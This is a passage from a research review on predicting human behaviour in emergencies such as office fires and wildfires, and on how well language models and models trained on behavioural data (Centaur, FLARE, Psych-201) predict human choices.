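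That is not enough to explain the office fire. Even if minutes in the smoke count as losses, the near exit is still much the better choice. To prefer the far door, a person would have to weigh the 10 percent chance that the near exit won't open as if it were more than 50 percent.

Fear might greatly distort how people weigh probabilities. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) found that people would typically pay 1 dollar to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 20 dollars, and 18 dollars to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid an electric shock, they would pay 7 dollars at 1 percent and 10 dollars at 99 percent. The probability mattered much less when the outcome was frightening. A worker who vividly imagines being trapped behind a stuck door may therefore react to a 10 percent chance of it much as she would to a 50 percent chance. A model that fits one probability weighting function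 π to choices about money and uses it for every situation would not capture this effect.

### The cost of thinking

The models so far describe errors without explaining why people make them. Resource-rational models treat an error as the price of saving time and effort. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, trace the idea from Herbert Simon to Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who in 2020 described people as maximising

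expected utility − cost of computation

In the model, a person chooses a way of deciding, such as following a habit or comparing the exits. Suppose a worker's habit is to leave by the far door, which takes three minutes. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that stopping to think would reveal a route that saves two minutes. Thinking would therefore save her an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds, before counting the time it takes. If it takes 15 seconds, she should stop and think. If fear slows her thinking to 40 seconds, she should go straight to the far door, even though the near exit is better.

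More dangerous smoke doesn't by itself change this result, because it makes time spent thinking and time spent on a longer route more harmful in the same proportion. But a deadline does, because if the corridor will be impassable in three minutes, even a few seconds of thought could make her lose the only route she is sure of. A modeller using this approach therefore needs to know what deadline someone faces as well as how frightened they are.

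Researchers make predictions from such a model by treating each thought as an action that takes time or effort and yields some information, then calculating when a person should stop thinking and act. Ho and Griffiths describe a study in which people chose between three snacks while a camera tracked their eyes. The model treated each moment of looking at a snack as a rough measurement of how much the person would enjoy it. It correctly predicted that people would look longer at the snacks they liked, since those were the ones they might choose.

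The same approach may explain why people dwell on the worst case. Someone who has time to imagine only two or three outcomes could easily miss a rare disaster. Ho and Griffiths note that concentrating on extreme outcomes makes her estimates less erratic but also biases them. By this reasoning, a frightened person who thinks mainly of being trapped may be using a sensible shortcut.

The weakness of these models is that nobody can directly observe how much effort a thought takes. A modeller who sets the effort values after seeing what people did can make almost any behaviour look rational, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could fit any goals to a person's behaviour. Behaviour that seems to save effort may also have another cause. Hu and colleagues gave language models puzzles about which two variables controlled an outcome. As the number of candidate variables grew, the models shifted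 from checking pairs one by one to ruling out many at a time, although their training had included no explicit penalty for using more computation.

Another family of models limits how far ahead people search. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) modelled a person as a planner who works out part of a route, follows it for a while and then plans again. To infer someone's goal, their program simulates many such planners with different goals and gives more weight to those whose actions match the person's. It can identify the goal even when the plan fails. Suppose a worker walks halfway to the far door, meets smoke and turns back to the near exit. A model that assumes perfect information and ideal reasoning has trouble explaining the detour. A model in which she plans only a few steps at a time can explain that she wanted to get out all along but hadn't thought beyond the first corridor.

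A model of bounded planning represents time pressure as a shorter search and experience as a longer one. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) found that people planned further ahead as they became more expert at a board game similar to four-in-a-row. But a short search doesn't explain why most people in the office pass an exit a few steps from their desks. A short search should make nearby options easier to find, so a bounded planner would go to the far door only because of a habit or a false belief.

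### Models learned from large datasets

With enough data, a modeller may not need to choose between these theories. Researchers can train a neural network on people's choices and let it find the patterns. In a 2015 competition, entrants predicted people's choices between gambles after seeing data on 90 pairs of gambles. According to Ho and Griffiths, models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine-learning methods. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won.

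Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) then collected choices for more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. To test each classic theory in its best form, they had a computer search for the utility function or probability weights that best fitted the choices. When trained on all the data, a neural network with no built-in theory predicted choices better than any existing psychological theory. A model that mixed several classic theories did equally well and reached high accuracy with far less data, which matters for emergencies because data on them are scarce.

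Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, did the same for choices whose outcome depends on what another person chooses. They generated 2,416 games in which each of two players picks one of two options. Online, 4,673 people played 20 games each, for a total of 93,460 choices, with a new opponent every time and no feedback until the end. Each model had to predict what share of players would pick each option in games it had not been trained on.

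The researchers scored the models by completeness, using random predictions as the crude rule and their best neural network's error as a stand-in for the lowest possible error, though a better model might have a lower error.

| Model | Completeness (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, with noise | 82% |
| Two steps, with noise and beliefs about others' noise | 86% |
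| One step, with noise that varies by game | 91% |
| Two steps, with noise and beliefs about it that vary by game | 96% |
| The same, with the number of steps also varying by game | 97% |

All the models except the Nash equilibrium also allow for people's dislike of risk. The 22 percent figure makes the Nash equilibrium look more accurate than it was, because it is based on how well the predictions tracked differences between games. In their preprint, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) also report average squared errors, by which assuming ideal play was less accurate than predicting at random. The errors were 0.163 for the Nash equilibrium, 0.088 for random predictions and 0.007 for the neural network.

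Much of the later improvement came from letting the noise vary between games. People responded less reliably to the payoffs when a game required more steps of reasoning, or when the payoffs were more variable or more unequal between the players. They were more reliable when one equilibrium was also the best outcome for both. In a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 people, players took longer and were less sure of their choices in games that scored higher on the researchers' complexity index, though both correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24. Beta therefore depends partly on the problem, and a value estimated from simple choices will be too high for confusing ones.

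These accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a model would predict people's behavior in a fire. The players were calm, could read every payoff on a screen and stood to win at most 50 cents on top of their fee. Zhu and colleagues warn that real situations are rarely so easy to quantify, since the outcomes and the other person's intentions may be unclear. They also studied differences between games, not between people, so a model that is 97 percent complete on their scale could still predict an individual player's choices poorly. Training a network on a wider range of experiments, as the developers of the language model Centaur did, can help it predict behavior in more kinds of tasks, but it can't learn the effects of terror from data on people who were not afraid.

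### What a usable theory of mind needs

A system that had to predict the office workers would need parts of several of these models. It would also have to keep its own knowledge separate from theirs. It may have a sensor showing that the near exit opens, but its prediction should depend on whether a worker knows that the exit is there. Ho and Griffiths describe neural networks that learned to predict simple artificial agents, including, to some extent, agents with false beliefs, with no theory of mind built in. They also cite tests in which standard networks had difficulty representing such beliefs, and suggest that a system probably needs some built-in structure to represent them well.

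It would also have to follow changes in people's emotional state. Suppose everyone is calm when the alarm sounds, and half of those still calm become stressed each minute. With the same figures as before, 88 percent of those who leave at once take the near exit, compared with 49 percent of those who leave after one minute and about 30 percent after two. A model that assumes a fixed share of calm people could correctly predict the total number who take the near exit and still be wrong about the first and last people to leave.

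The effects of stress can even reverse within an hour. In one experiment, people tested three times within an hour of a stressful task were less averse to risk at first and more averse by the end. This is also a problem for inverse inference. Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) point out that inferring preferences from choices assumes that the preferences stay the same while the choices are being made, which the effects of stress call into question. A system that combined a worker's choices before, during and after the fire might infer preferences she never had at any one time.

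People differ in how strongly they react to stress, and a useful model also has to include what other people say and do. Under the simple stress-and-habit model, stressed workers would follow their habit even if told to use the near exit. But at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, most people left by the side exits once staff had told them to. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers on theory of mind for AI, add that trust, reputation, fear of exclusion and vulnerability to physical harm shape how people reason. They ask whether a machine can understand people without sharing these pressures. To predict that a worker won't leave before her manager does, a system may only need to represent her worry about what he will think.

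Finally, the system can't be sure which model is right. It should make a prediction for each combination of belief, emotional state and model, and weight it by how likely that combination is:

P(a) = sum of P(b, s, m) × P(a | b, s, m)

Here a is the action, b is what the person believes, s is her emotional state and m is the model of how she decides. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to stress and ignorance as explanations of how people behaved in the first fire, and everyone has since seen the near exit. It predicts that 30 percent will use that exit in the next fire if stress was the cause, and 88 percent if ignorance was. The average forecast is 59 percent, but the two separate forecasts would be more useful to a fire crew.

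The system would then need to revise its view as people moved. In the workshop collection, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe a program that introduces online students to one another. If it mistakes a student's birthplace for her current home, she can tell it, and the program finds the faulty step and corrects its record. People fleeing a fire won't stop to correct the building's software, but the movements of the first few to leave their seats provide similar feedback. If they walk past a nearby exit they have all been shown, they probably know it is there, and the system should ask a member of staff to stand at that exit and call people over.

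## How well language models predict ordinary human choices

A modeller who wants to predict how office workers will behave in a fire has to choose between theories of noise, habit and limited planning. A language model has no such theory built in and relies on what it learned from text and later training. Researchers have tested how well this predicts ordinary choices, such as those in gambles, purchases and bargaining games, because data on these are plentiful.

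### Choosing, imitating and predicting

Suppose 65 out of 100 people choose a certain 5 dollars over a 60 percent chance of 10 dollars, even though the gamble pays 6 dollars on average. A researcher could ask a language model which option it would take itself, ask it to answer as one of these people, or ask it how many of them take the 5 dollars.

A good answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another. A model choosing for itself can reasonably take the gamble. A model imitating these people should take the 5 dollars in about 65 of every 100 runs. A model predicting the share who take the 5 dollars should predict 65 percent, but if it predicts one person at a time, it should predict the 5 dollars every time. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), which covers simulated negotiations, calls a model that looks for the best move a "solver" and one that reproduces the spread of human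 behaviour a "sampler". A model can excel at negotiating and still be a poor sampler. How a model gambles is therefore weak evidence of what it would predict about people.

### Predicting choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues tested language models' predictions directly, using a large collection of gambles assembled by Joshua Peterson and colleagues. They kept 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people, and gave them to five models from the first half of 2024. For comparison, they used the expected-value rule, which always picks the gamble with the higher average payout.

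The main measure was correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting a person's choice, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the expected-value rule, while people's actual choices correlated only 0.48 with it. The predictions correlated 0.61 with what people chose.

GPT-4o thus did better than the rule it nearly followed, since the rule alone correlates 0.48 with people's choices. The three figures also give the correlation that remains between the predictions and the choices after removing what both share with the rule:

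(0.61 − 0.48 × 0.94) / √((1 − 0.48²) × (1 − 0.94²)) ≈ 0.5

GPT-4o departed from the rule much less often than people did, but its departures tended to be in the same direction as theirs.

Liu and colleagues also asked for the share of people who would choose each gamble, and had the models choose between the gambles themselves.

| GPT-4o's task, with reasoning (Liu and colleagues) | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with people's choices | Mean squared error against people's choices |
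|---|---|---|---|
| Predict one person's choice | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Predict the share of people | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Make the choice | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

The researchers describe the last task as simulating a participant. But its prompt only presents a choice between two gambling machines and doesn't include an instruction to answer as a person would, so the task measures the model's own choices. Asking for a share gave the lowest error, probably because a percentage, unlike a single choice, can express doubt.

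Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier and no more accurate overall. GPT-4-Turbo did best, with a correlation of 0.60 with people's choices and 0.41 with the rule. The researchers fitted 18 theories of choice to its answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually weighed probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them, treating a 1 percent chance the same as a 99 percent chance. Reasoning raised every model's correlation with people's choices, but it also increased the squared error for three of the four models tested with and without it, because the reasoned answers were nearly always all-or-nothing.

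The prompt's wording may explain part of the result, because it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that followed this literally would apply the expected-value rule, regardless of what it had learned about how people gamble.

A result in the appendix supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions for people of various ages and both sexes, and then for a monkey. With reasoning, its predictions for people correlated about 0.97 with the rule and 0.53 to 0.55 with actual human choices. Its predictions for the monkey correlated 0.87 with the rule and 0.63 with human choices. GPT-4o treated the monkey as less rational than a person, and this brought its predictions closer to what people chose. If it had merely added random errors for the monkey, the match with human choices would have got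 worse.

A table in the same appendix lists the correlation between the reasoned predictions and the rule as 0.54 or lower, far below the main figure of 0.94. Two of its entries are identical to those in the table beside it, so the discrepancy may be a copying error. The test with ages and sexes agrees with the main figure.

Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the same choices, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-4o predicted them worse than a person would. They cite David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich (2006), who found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really are. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compared how well language models and human raters predicted the responses of people described in short scenarios to a digital health programme. The models' predictions were about as good as the raters', and both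 differed from real behaviour. Some raters said they would have needed to know more about the people.

### Inferring what people want

GPT-4o came much closer to human judgment when it inferred preferences from choices. For this test, Liu and colleagues adapted an experiment by Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp (2017), in which participants ranked 47 choices between bags of coloured candy by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular colour. For example, someone who takes a single black candy over a bag of four other colours probably likes black a lot, whereas someone who takes the only bag on offer reveals no preference.

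The language models compared 1,081 pairs of choices, and the researchers turned the results into rankings. When GPT-4o used reasoning, its ranking had a 0.97 correlation with the human ranking. The human ranking had a 0.98 correlation with a model that treats the chooser as noisily rational and applies Bayes' rule. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87, but was still higher than its correlation with any of the rational models.

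This agreement between observers doesn't show that either the people or GPT-4o were right about what the choosers wanted. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match people's expectations of how others behave better than they match actual behavior. An assistant like this could seem perceptive to its users while sharing their mistakes. For example, if it saw a worker walk to the far door, it might conclude, as a colleague would, that she had a good reason.

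### Newer models

The models in that study are more than two years old. Later studies tested newer models on related tasks, but with different gambles and questions, so they can't show whether a current model would make the same predictions as GPT-4o.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 Americans chose between gambles. Models trained to reason, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value rule, while conversational models had correlations below 0.5. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched people most closely, at only 0.42. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

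The conversational models were less rational, but often in ways that people are not. Swapping the order of two gambles, or describing them as losses instead of gains, changed their choices much more than it changed people's. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and people's choices on these differed greatly from the rule, so the exact figures might not hold for other gambles.

Newer models can also match people's behaviour, possibly for the wrong reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice between standard and premium versions of a product, such as a chef's knife. A sentence before the choice described the purchase as a treat or as a practical necessity. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase was described as a treat, and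 people's choices shift in the same direction.

The researchers were testing the theory that this happens because a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. They checked for both changes by varying the prices and descriptions given to the ten models whose answer probabilities they could read. Both changes appeared in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue. If the theory is right about people, a forecaster that copied these models would predict the effect of the cue correctly but might be wrong about the effect of a price rise.

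Both studies measured the models' own choices, but some studies in which models simulate people have also found them too rational. In experiments on business decisions such as how much stock to order, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that the models reproduced human biases but on average came closer to the best decision than people did. Models also make errors that excessive rationality doesn't explain. When GPT-4o and o1-mini simulated people choosing between lotteries in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), both avoided risk more than real people did, whereas a model that followed the expected-value rule would have ignored risk.

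*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well recent models predict people. It tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 12 tasks that included economic games and personality surveys. In one task, models predicted a person's next move in a game from their moves in earlier rounds. The general-purpose models predicted the average better than the spread, because they underestimated how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data captured the spread better but were often worse at predicting individuals. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 were among the strongest, though the tasks were difficult for every model.

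### Psych-201

A base model only predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant or a problem-solver through post-training, which rewards answers that people like or that are correct. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a model's predictions of human behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments.

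Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. In one experiment, people judged whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The model reads the transcript up to a response, and the researchers record the probability it gives to what the person did next. They score this with the logarithmic loss used earlier for the two-door forecasts, so lower is better. The model doesn't have to play a part or answer a question.

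The most accurate model was Qwen2.5-72B, with an average loss of 1.557, equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of 21 percent. This loss isn't comparable with the figures for the two doors, because many experiments offered more than two possible responses.

Post-training made predictions worse in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families of open models. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason and 0.07 for those trained to process images. These effects are small. If the losses follow a bell curve, a loss drawn at random from a reasoning model would be higher than one drawn from its base model about 54 percent of the time. The largest differences were in experiments on language and reasoning.

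Newer generations of Qwen had base models that predicted people better, but post-training worsened their predictions more. The gap between the base models and the versions trained to follow instructions was 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer assistants don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones, because they start from better base models.

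Post-training might make models overconfident, but that can't be the only reason their predictions get worse, because Binz and colleagues found that the share of correct first guesses also fell. Overconfidence alone would increase the expected loss without lowering that share. For example, suppose a base model gives the far door a probability of 70 percent, which is correct, and post-training raises this to 95 percent. The expected loss rises from 0.61 to 0.93, but both models rank the far door first and are right equally often.

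They also tested whether personal details help. Before the transcript, they added an interview giving the person's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any diagnosis and questionnaire results on record. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It stayed small even in experiments on how children and adults differ, where age should matter, possibly because the model already had the person's earlier responses from the same session, which may be more informative than their age.

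This comparison leaves out most of today's leading models because their developers don't release the base versions. So the results can't show how much post-training affects GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, or whether their greater general ability makes up for it.

### Where post-training helps

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) reported more mixed results in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They tested 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. The people played against language models, though most were not told this. For each pair and type of game, the researchers checked which model's predictions correlated better with what people did.

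| Type of choice (Shapira and colleagues) | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the longer games, among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation with human decisions was typically higher than the post-trained model's by 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation. But in the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model did better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model did better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4.

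Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pushes predictions towards how people ought to behave. This helps in simple games, where people often do roughly what theory recommends. In the single-round games, taken from Zhu and colleagues' collection, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium. Over several rounds, people begin to bluff, bear grudges and punish each other, so predictions based on how they ought to behave become less accurate.

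A standard formula for post-training shows how this could happen:

P_new(x) ∝ P_base(x) × exp(r(x) / c)

P_base(x) is the probability that the base model gives to an answer x, r(x) is the reward for that answer, and c sets how closely the trained model must stay to the base model. Suppose a base model gives a 60 percent chance that a cheated player will retaliate and a 40 percent chance that she will forgive. If the reward for "forgive" is higher by 1 and c is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiveness by e², or about 7.4. The trained model gives forgiveness a probability of 83 percent and retaliation 17 percent. This account assumes that rewarding what the model itself says also changes its predictions about others.

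The results for lotteries seem to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training made predictions worse in every area. The methods may explain some of the difference. Binz and colleagues gave the models a person's earlier responses and used a score that heavily penalizes overconfidence. Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery on its own and used correlation, so an overconfident model could still score well if it ranked the lotteries correctly. Whether post-training makes a model worse at predicting people depends partly on the situation and partly on how researchers measure it.

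### Centaur

Further training can also improve predictions. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of the open model Llama 3.1 70B trained on about ten million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The training raised the probability that the model gave to what people had actually done, rather than rewarding good answers.

When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the experiments in Psych-201 that it had not seen, its predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). That gain is twice the average loss from training a model to reason. The same researcher led both projects, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

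Critics accept much of the evidence that Centaur predicts well but dispute what this shows. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025) found that when Centaur generated choices itself, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. The usual test gives Centaur a real person's earlier choices before each prediction. When it simulates a participant, it has only its own earlier choices to continue from, so predicting well on the usual test doesn't guarantee that it can simulate people accurately.

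Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) removed the instructions from some of the tasks, or replaced them with an order to keep giving the same answer. Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices well, although someone who understood the new instructions would have answered differently. This suggests that the model relied partly on patterns in the sequence of answers. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) reported that Centaur could recall a string of 256 digits, whereas people typically manage about seven, so it doesn't share the memory limits that cause many human errors.

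These objections matter most to psychologists who want a theory of the mind, since a system that only needs forecasts can use any pattern that works. But relying on a person's earlier answers would be a serious weakness in an emergency, because a worker in her first fire has no earlier answers for the system to use.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model may predict people poorly because it never learned how they behave, or because the question didn't elicit what it had learned. One way to tell is to change the question without adding any information about people. If the predictions improve, the model already had the knowledge. GPT-4o predicted people better after being asked about a monkey, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions in the stories about everyday life improved greatly when it was reminded of its own earlier answer.

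Telling a post-trained model to predict what a human would do doesn't always make it as accurate as its base model. Shapira and colleagues gave both models in each pair that instruction in bargaining and negotiation games, and the base model still did better in 105 of 108 comparisons. Giving the models an emotional character to play made no real difference either.

Shapira and colleagues nevertheless think that post-trained models retain information about how people behave, because losing it would worsen their predictions everywhere, and they do better than base models on lotteries and single-round games. This is good evidence against general damage, but weaker evidence that the models can still predict retaliation and grudges, since post-training could remove that ability without harming predictions of simple games. Under the formula for post-training, anyone who knows the rewards can recover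 the base model's probabilities, but real training follows the formula only approximately.

Success after further training is harder to interpret, because the training gives models new data and may also draw out what they already knew. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, trained GPT-4o on people's choices between lotteries described in words. The model then predicted such choices better than models that combined machine learning with psychological theory. Huang and colleagues found that training on varied behavioural data could improve predictions of both individuals and groups.

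The models seem to lack some knowledge. Neither base nor post-trained models predicted much better when given a person's age, education or diagnosis, even though their training data presumably included a great deal about how such groups differ. Older people are more cautious on average, but that isn't enough to predict how cautious a particular 70-year-old will be. Predicting that may require more data about her, which a better question to the model can't supply.

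A chatbot's first answer is therefore a poor measure of what an AI system could predict. The developer still has the base model and can train a version on human choices, as Centaur's developers did. A system that recorded its forecasts could also try several ways of wording the question, including asking about monkeys, and keep whichever predicted best.

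## How well AI systems predict behaviour in emergencies and crises

Models that predict ordinary choices well usually use a person's earlier answers or thousands of similar choices by other people, and both kinds of data are scarce for emergencies. Researchers have rarely compared an AI system's predictions with what people did in real danger, and the closest they have come is a study of wildfires. Most other evidence comes from language models playing evacuees or national leaders. How the models behave in these roles is only indirect evidence of how well they would predict a frightened person's behaviour.

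### Who left and who stayed in three wildfires

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceptions to Decisions*, used language models to predict whether people had left their homes in three American wildfires: the 2018 Carr fire and 2019 Kincade fire in California, and the 2021 Marshall fire in Colorado. About five to fifteen months after each fire, residents had answered surveys about their households, their earlier plans, the warnings they received and how dangerous the fire had seemed. About 54 percent of respondents left in the Marshall fire, 81 percent in the Kincade fire and 89 percent in the Carr fire.

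The researchers' method, FLARE, draws on a theory that people's perceptions of a hazard shape how they respond to a disaster. It first uses statistics to select the survey answers most closely related to residents' perceptions of two things, the threat of injury or death and the risk to their home and neighbourhood. A language model then summarises how the resident saw the fire, scores each perception from 1 to 5, and reasons step by step to predict whether the resident left. During training, the program stores each wrong prediction with the model's explanation of the error. For each new resident, it adds the most similar past errors to the prompt.

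Chen and colleagues compared FLARE with three statistical methods and with GPT-4o without these aids. The statistical methods were logistic regression, which gives each survey answer a weight; a random forest, which combines many decision trees; and a hybrid choice model, which estimates perceived threat and risk as hidden quantities.

| Method, all three fires (Chen and colleagues) | Correct predictions | Share of those who stayed that it identified |
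|---|---|---|
| FLARE with Claude 3.5 | 89.5% | 75% |
| FLARE with GPT-4o | 81.6% | 95.5% |
| FLARE with o3-mini | 79.0% | 86% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.8% | 31% |
| Random forest | 73.5% | 55% |
| Hybrid choice model | 73.2% | 47% |
| Logistic regression | 69.7% | 54% |

Guessing that every respondent left would have been correct for 74 to 77 percent of them. (This is a range because the paper gives two sizes for the Carr sample.) None of the four comparison methods clearly beat that guess, so they are weak baselines.

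The comparison may also have been unfair. A method's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on people who stayed and on people who left, weighted by the number of each, so the share who stayed can be calculated from the published figures. It works out at about 25 percent for FLARE with Claude 3.5, 34 percent for the random forest and 16 percent for GPT-4o alone. Either the methods were tested on different groups of people or some of the figures are misprints. FLARE probably did better than the other methods, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

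A harder test is to train a system on one fire and have it predict behaviour in another, as it would have to in real use. Trained on the Marshall fire and tested on the Kincade fire, FLARE's best version was right 76.5 percent of the time. The random forest scored 80 percent by predicting that everyone would leave, so it identified none of the people who stayed. FLARE identified 87 percent of them, though only 43 percent of the people it predicted would stay did so. Despite its lower accuracy, FLARE's forecast would be far more useful to a rescue crew. When trained on Kincade and tested on Marshall, FLARE was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the best other method.

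Part of FLARE's success came from other residents' cases. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 81.6 to 74.0 percent when the researchers removed the stored errors, and to 76.8 percent when they removed the estimated perceptions. The test set had roughly 200 people, so removing the estimated perceptions led to about ten fewer correct predictions.

Those estimates were most accurate for residents who had given middling ratings of 2 to 4, and least accurate for those with the strongest and weakest feelings about the fire. When residents had rated the risk at 5, the model usually estimated 3, and when they had rated the threat at 1, it often estimated 2. Chen and colleagues point out that extreme perceptions often drive the decision to leave or stay, because people who see great danger tend to leave and people who see almost none may ignore every warning. An estimator with little information about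 someone makes smaller errors on average if it stays near the middle of the scale, so the errors needn't mean that the model misunderstands fear. The prompt may also have contributed, since it described the model as "an expert at rational reasoning", though the researchers didn't test other wordings.

FLARE also relied on survey answers rather than observed behaviour. Residents answered months later, when they knew whether their homes had burned, and this may have changed how much danger they remembered feeling. FLARE reconstructed their past decisions using their answers about the fire itself, including whether they had been in an area under an evacuation order. A system forecasting on the day would have to guess many of those answers. The surveys also left out some things that could matter, such as whether people knew of other routes or an open shelter. FLARE's prediction of whether a resident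 left doesn't show whether they panicked, since people may leave calmly or stay because they are too frightened to move.

### Language models as evacuees

Researchers can't start real fires to study how people react, so some use language models to simulate a building's occupants. In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations*, Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues (2026) simulated a fire in an office with two exits. Each of the 600 agents received up to five alerts, 30 seconds apart, ranging from a slight possibility of fire on another floor to thick smoke spreading fast. After each alert, an open model from OpenAI chose whether the agent would evacuate, continue working or panic. An agent that panicked stood still until somebody helped it.

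The researchers gave each agent one of six personalities, described in a list of adjectives. The list for neurotic agents included "anxious", "impulsive" and "emotionally unstable", and most of these agents chose to panic. All the conscientious agents left, but only 20 percent of the extraverted ones did. One extraverted agent wrote that it could see thick smoke and flames but didn't want to lose progress on its code.

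These results show that the model followed its instructions. A person told to act anxious and impulsive would probably also choose "panic" from a list of three answers, but that choice wouldn't be evidence of how anxious people behave in fires. Other instructions produced equally uniform behaviour in another test, where agents could stop to rescue a neurotic colleague who had panicked. The agreeable and neutral agents always helped, and the conscientious and open ones never did. The prompts for the conscientious and open agents also described them as "unaltruistic" and "uncooperative", because each personality scored high on one trait and low on the other four. In the World Trade Center, by contrast, about a third of survivors said they had helped others before leaving their floor.

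Calzolari and colleagues leave comparison with real evacuations to future work. They also fix in advance which exit people use, which a forecast would need to predict. Every agent who leaves takes the best route to the nearest exit, so the simulation could never produce an office in which 70 percent of the staff walk past it.

Emotions can also spread from one simulated evacuee to another. In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated a crowd in which each agent had a limited view of its neighbours' faces, gestures and movements, could hear a scream from 20 metres away and could feel the pressure of the crowd. About every three seconds, a language model updated each agent's emotions and chose how the agent would show them. Earlier crowd models usually had a rule that passed emotion from one person to the next. Durupinar's had none, but alarm still spread outwards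 from the first frightened agents, and the share of alarmed agents levelled off above zero.

This result is more interesting than a neurotic agent panicking, because nobody told the other agents to become alarmed. But the language model had presumably been trained on many stories in which a scream sets off a stampede, and it may have been continuing one. Durupinar also found that how emotion spread depended on which of four language models ran the agents. If one model's crowd panics and another's stays calm in the same situation, at most one of them can be predicting human behaviour accurately. Durupinar says the approach still needs validation against human crowds before it can contribute to evacuation research.

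Researchers can use human data to design a simulation without using it to test the results. Mendoza and colleagues used a published dataset of people's route choices in virtual buildings to shape the prompts for their simulated evacuees. The evacuees then had to find their way through a small grid of streets with spreading fire, smoke and traffic. To validate the behaviour, the researchers placed one cautious agent and one risk-taking agent near a fire and confirmed that the cautious one kept further away. This checks that each agent acts in character but doesn't compare the agents with real people. A cautious person might go closer to the fire to fetch a child, for example.

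Mendoza and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has step-by-step records of people's decisions in a disaster to compare with their agents' output. Phone data show how crowds move, but privacy rules often prevent researchers from seeing individual routes. The researchers plan to put their agents through the same junctions that people faced in the virtual buildings and compare the choices. Surprise drills would allow a similar test. A simulation of the drill at the Newcastle underground station, for instance, should show passengers reacting slowly to a bell and quickly to a spoken explanation. A new drill would be a better test, because a language model may have been trained on the published Newcastle results.

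### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

The simulated evacuees chose what to do but made no predictions about other people. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), however, collected predictions in a simulated nuclear crisis. Payne, of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

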